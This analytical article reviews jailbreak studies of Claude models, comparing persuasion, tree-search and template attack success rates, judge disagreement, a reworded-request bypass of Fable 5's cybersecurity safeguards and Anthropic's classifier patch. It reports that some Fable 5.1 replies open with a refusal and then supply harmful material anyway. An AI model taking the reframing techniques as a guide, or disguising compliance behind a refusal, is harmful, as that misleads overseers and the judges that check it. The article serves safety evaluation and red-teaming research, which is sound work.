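| Persuasion, out of 7,826 | 235 (3.00%) | 33 (0.42%) | 597 (7.63%) |
| Tree search (TAP), out of 7,826 | 667 (8.52%) | 393 (5.02%) | 685 (8.75%) |
| **Persuasion and tree search, out of 15,652** | **902 (5.76%)** | **426 (2.72%)** | **1,282 (8.19%)** |

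### Static templates on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Franco doesn't give a separate result for the DAN-style role-play, but its attack success rate (ASR) can have been at most 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Franco tried all 7,826 requests in each of the six disguises, and these limits assume that the role-play produced every success, including all 80 on Opus 4.8. In early 2023, several versions of DAN worked on ChatGPT nearly every time.

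This part of the study comes closest to replaying old prompts, because the wording around each request is fixed. But a DAN-style template may not match any prompt that people shared in 2023, and six templates are a small sample of what exists.

Franco concludes that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack against frontier models. The results support this for two models from one company, but other tests suggest it doesn't hold for every developer. When Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, role-play and templates were the most effective type of attack. Static combinations of known techniques also broke Grok 4.5 hundreds of times in FAR.AI's tests.

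0DIN, a programme that pays researchers to report jailbreaks, runs its whole catalogue on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

Franco's six templates failed on Opus 4.8 more than 99.8% of the time, which is consistent with 0DIN's result because the two tests measured different things. Franco measured how often a few well-known disguises work across thousands of requests, while 0DIN counted jailbreaks from a collection that people had submitted because they had worked on some model. Someone who picks from a large catalogue can succeed far more often than the average template does.

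Hall takes the counts as evidence that Anthropic's models have become harder to jailbreak with each release. That is probably right, but the size of the improvement is doubtful. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release, and Hall says this cut the testing short, so the count of 11 is a minimum. Researchers may also have developed many of the catalogue's jailbreaks on older Claude models, which would put those models at a disadvantage. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or explain what counted as a jailbreak that "worked", and 0DIN promotes its own scanning tool in the same article.

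### Persuasion on Fable 5.1

The attack success rate across persuasion and tree search together fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models.

Most of the rise in attack success from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from persuasion, which succeeded 18 times as often on the newer model, while tree search succeeded 1.7 times as often. On Fable 5.1, one persuasive rewrite worked almost as well as the full tree search, which makes it the better choice for an attacker with limited resources.

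The increase was uneven across topics. These are six of the ten categories:

| ASR by category | Tree search: Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Persuasion: Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Criminal and economic | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 15.7% |
| Ethical and social, such as hate speech | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 11.3% |
| Advice and manipulation | 5.0% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 8.2% |
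| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Privacy | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Fable 5.1 became easier to persuade again, but mostly on different subjects from Opus 4.8. Persuasion had worked best on Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, and that model was weaker on technical requests, including ransomware and phishing (26.7%). The cybersecurity weakness hardly came back in Fable 5.1, which did worst on economic crime and abusive speech. On requests about psychological manipulation, the two attacks together succeeded 45.6% of the time. Franco suggests that Fable 5.1 accepts requests that come with a plausible professional reason, such as a compliance team that wants to model fraud.

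Fable 5.1 showed almost no improvement over Fable 5 on child safety when both attack methods are counted, with 75 successful attacks compared with 77. Under tree search alone, child safety seems to be the exception to the regression, since successes fell from 76 to 41, a drop of 46%. Franco treats this drop as evidence that targeted repairs work, and describes it as "nearly halved" in one passage and as more than halved in others. Under persuasion, successes rose from 1 to 34.

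### Whether the judges explain the rise

Judges disagree sharply about persuasion attacks, as Nguyen and colleagues found on small open models. Franco's five judges also varied in strictness, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which confirmed 20.0% of the flagged replies, to GPT-6 Astra Pro, which confirmed 66.5%.

Franco kept every judge's verdict, which makes it possible to recalculate the results under other rules:

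| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 under every rule, and the ratio between their results grew from 2.2 to 5.0 as the rules became stricter. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less certain, because Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 under the rules that required only one or two votes.

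The persuasion gap existed before the panel voted. The first scorer, which was the same model in both cases, had flagged about 61 persuasion replies from Fable 5 and about 830 from Fable 5.1. These counts are inferred from the share of flagged replies that the panel confirmed, which was 54.1% for Fable 5 and 71.8% for Fable 5.1.

Franco also read some of the confirmed replies from Fable 5.1. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then gave the harmful material anyway, for example by listing manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". A judge that read only the opening would have counted these as safe. Anthropic had noticed the same pattern in the model's replies about illegal drugs.

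### Prompts that got no reply

The three models also differed in how often they replied at all. Across persuasion and tree search, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 in 56.1% and Fable 5.1 in 76.4%. An empty reply can't contain anything harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will have a low ASR even if its actual answers are no safer. Franco therefore recalculated the rates using only the attempts that drew a reply:

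ASR among answered attempts = ASR among all attempts / share of attempts answered

The shares in the table below follow from the two published rates:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Share answered | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| **Tree search, answered attempts** | **10.13%** | **9.74%** | **12.07%** |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
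| Share answered | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| **Persuasion, answered attempts** | **3.07%** | **0.69%** | **9.50%** |

For tree search, Fable 5 answered only about half of the attempts, so the correction nearly doubles its rate and narrows the gap between it and Fable 5.1 from 3.7 percentage points to 2.3. For persuasion, the correction changes little. Fable 5.1's rate is still about 14 times Fable 5's, compared with 18 times before.

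The study's table gives corrected tree-search figures of 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1, but its limitations section gives the gap as "exactly zero". With several thousand answered attempts per model, a gap of 2.3 points is too large to be due to chance. The "exactly zero" line may be left over from an earlier draft, since another passage still gives Fable 5's tree-search total as 477, the count from the first version, instead of 393.

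Franco doesn't explain why the replies were empty, and whether the correction is appropriate depends on the cause. One possible cause is a safety classifier, a filter outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, both Fable models have these classifiers, and a block reaches the programmer as a normal response marked as a refusal. If classifiers caused the empty replies, those replies are part of the protection, and the uncorrected rates better describe what an attacker would get. The corrected rates are better if technical faults caused them.

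The cybersecurity classifier alone probably can't account for the 44% of attempts on Fable 5 that went unanswered, because only about 9% of the requests concern cybersecurity. Classifiers for other topics, the model itself or the service that relayed Franco's requests may have contributed.

Some blocked requests might also have gone to another model. In a different test, described in DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, tasks that Fable 5 flagged switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. If that had happened often in Franco's study, Fable 5's cybersecurity results should have resembled those of Opus 4.8, but its tree-search ASR in that category was 0.6%, compared with 11.4% for Opus 4.8.

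The correction also scores each model on whichever prompts that model answered, although Franco writes that the persuasion gap remains among prompts that all the models answered. Fable 5 may have answered mainly the milder prompts, which would make its answers look safer than they'd be on the full set. Comparing only the prompts that both Fable models answered would be fairer.

### The attacking model changed too

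Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a different attacker. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrote the prompts in the first round, and a 27-billion-parameter version of the newer Qwen3.8 wrote them in the second. Both were open models modified so that they wouldn't refuse to write attacks. If the newer attacker is better at persuasion, Fable 5.1 would look weaker than Fable 5 even if the two were equally robust.

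Franco acknowledges this problem and gives three reasons why the attacker can't explain everything. One is that the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. This is only weak evidence, because a newer model of the same size can be much more capable.

Another reason is that a stronger attacker should do better with every method, but the gap was large for persuasion and, according to the mistaken line, zero for tree search. With the correct figures, Fable 5.1 did worse under both methods. A better attacker also need not help both methods equally. Tree search makes many attempts and keeps the promising ones, so it can make up for an attacker that writes mediocre prompts, but the persuasion attack gets only one try.

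Franco's remaining argument is that a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer, yet child-safety failures fell under tree search. But the scorer that guided the search had also changed. Qwen3.7 Max scored the attempts in the first round, while the attacking model scored its own attempts on Fable 5.1. The panel confirmed 94% of the tree-search replies that the new scorer flagged, compared with 60% for Fable 5. The new scorer may have been more selective and missed harmful replies that the old one would have sent to the panel. If so, some of the apparent improvement in child safety comes from the scoring, and the tree-search total for Fable 5.1 is too low.

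The results for Opus 4.8 are better evidence than any of these. The older attacker succeeded 235 times against Opus 4.8 and only 33 times against Fable 5, so it could write prompts that worked, and Fable 5 resisted them better. For the change of attacker to explain the whole rise on Fable 5.1, the newer Qwen would have to be about 18 times as effective as the older attacker at persuading the same model. That seems unlikely, though nobody has measured it.

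Franco says attacking Fable 5 again with the newer Qwen would settle the question. It may be even simpler to send Fable 5.1 the persuasion prompts from the first round word for word, since they don't depend on the target's replies and Franco's software logs every attempt. If the old prompts also worked hundreds of times on Fable 5.1, the attacker could not be the cause.

Franco also reports no baseline rates, so some of the rise may come from Fable 5.1 being more willing to answer in general. Anthropic's tests of plainly worded harmful requests showed a decline between these two generations. This makes a real change in the model more likely, but also suggests that persuasion doesn't explain all of the rise.

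Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but the 18-fold increase is not a reliable measure of how much easier. A weakness that Anthropic had largely removed seems to have returned. The study doesn't show whether the archived prompts or the old templates work again, because the attacker wrote new prompts for Fable 5.1 and Franco never ran the templates on it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and its new classifier

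Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of a highly publicized patch to the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with the less restricted Mythos 5. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to it the next day.

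The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Willison (2026) relays security researcher Katie Moussouris's account that the bypass was essentially a reworded request, since Fable 5 refused a security review but did ordinary repair work on the same code.

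Anthropic responded by training a new classifier to recognise this behaviour. The classifier is separate from the model, and Anthropic doesn't mention retraining Fable 5 itself. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic gives no results for reworded versions of the technique, so it's hard to tell how well the classifier works beyond the reported case.

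When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the user may still get a similar answer despite the patch. A researcher who replays the technique has to check which model replied, or she could record a successful jailbreak of Fable 5 when the classifier had worked as intended.

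People disagree about how serious the original bypass was. Anthropic calls it minor and says it gave access only to routine defensive work. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and Anthropic says the technique unblocked only requests within that margin.

A separate jailbreak claim emerged in the days after the launch. Hall attributes it to a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator and says it caused the government's order. In its own account, Anthropic attributes the order to the Amazon report and doesn't mention Pliny. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied that the claimed jailbreak was a real one. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said no one had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

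Part of the disagreement is about what should count. Soon after the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0, even if it works every time.

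On this scale, an old jailbreak can become less severe without any patch. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, when the flaw was new. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same reply from the same model would score 0.

The scale also explains how two very different reports on Fable 5.1 can both be true. Anthropic says in its system card that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Franco counted 1,282 harmful replies, but few were about cybersecurity, and the study didn't measure whether the replies gave an attacker anything new.

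The classifiers' restrictions have also changed since June. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is most of what the Amazon researchers had to trick Fable 5 into doing. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reports that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false alarms and that the model is still not allowed to write exploits. If Fable 5.1 found vulnerabilities when someone replayed the June technique, that could simply be permitted behaviour.

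### Which Fable 5 the study tested

Franco's results for Fable 5 predate the new classifier. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026) dates the first version of the study to 15 June, when the model was already offline. Unless Franco had early access, the attacks took place between 9 and 12 June.

The revised version reports the same numbers of attempts on Fable 5 as the first, so Franco evidently kept the old replies and had the new panel judge them again. The first version used three judges and required two to agree. One of them confirmed 99–100% of the flagged replies, so a reply nearly always needed only one vote from the other two. With the new panel, confirmed jailbreaks fell from 1,620 to 1,315 on Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 on Fable 5. Re-scoring the saved replies gave all three models the same final judges, even though Franco had tested them months apart.

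The comparison is between Fable 5 with its launch safeguards and Fable 5.1 with safeguards from September or later. It could not include the version of Fable 5 that people used from July, which had updated filters and might have done even better on cybersecurity than the version Franco tested.

The missing version matters less for the persuasion result. The largest increases on Fable 5.1 were in economic crime, abusive speech and manipulation. The July classifier targeted a cybersecurity technique, and Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers. The increases more likely came from a change in the model, or in classifiers for other topics, than from the changes to the cybersecurity filters.

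Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which it announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). By early December, no one appeared to have published a re-test of Fable 5.2 with either the old templates or the persuasion attack, so it is not known whether persuasion works as well on Fable 5.2 as it did on Fable 5.1.
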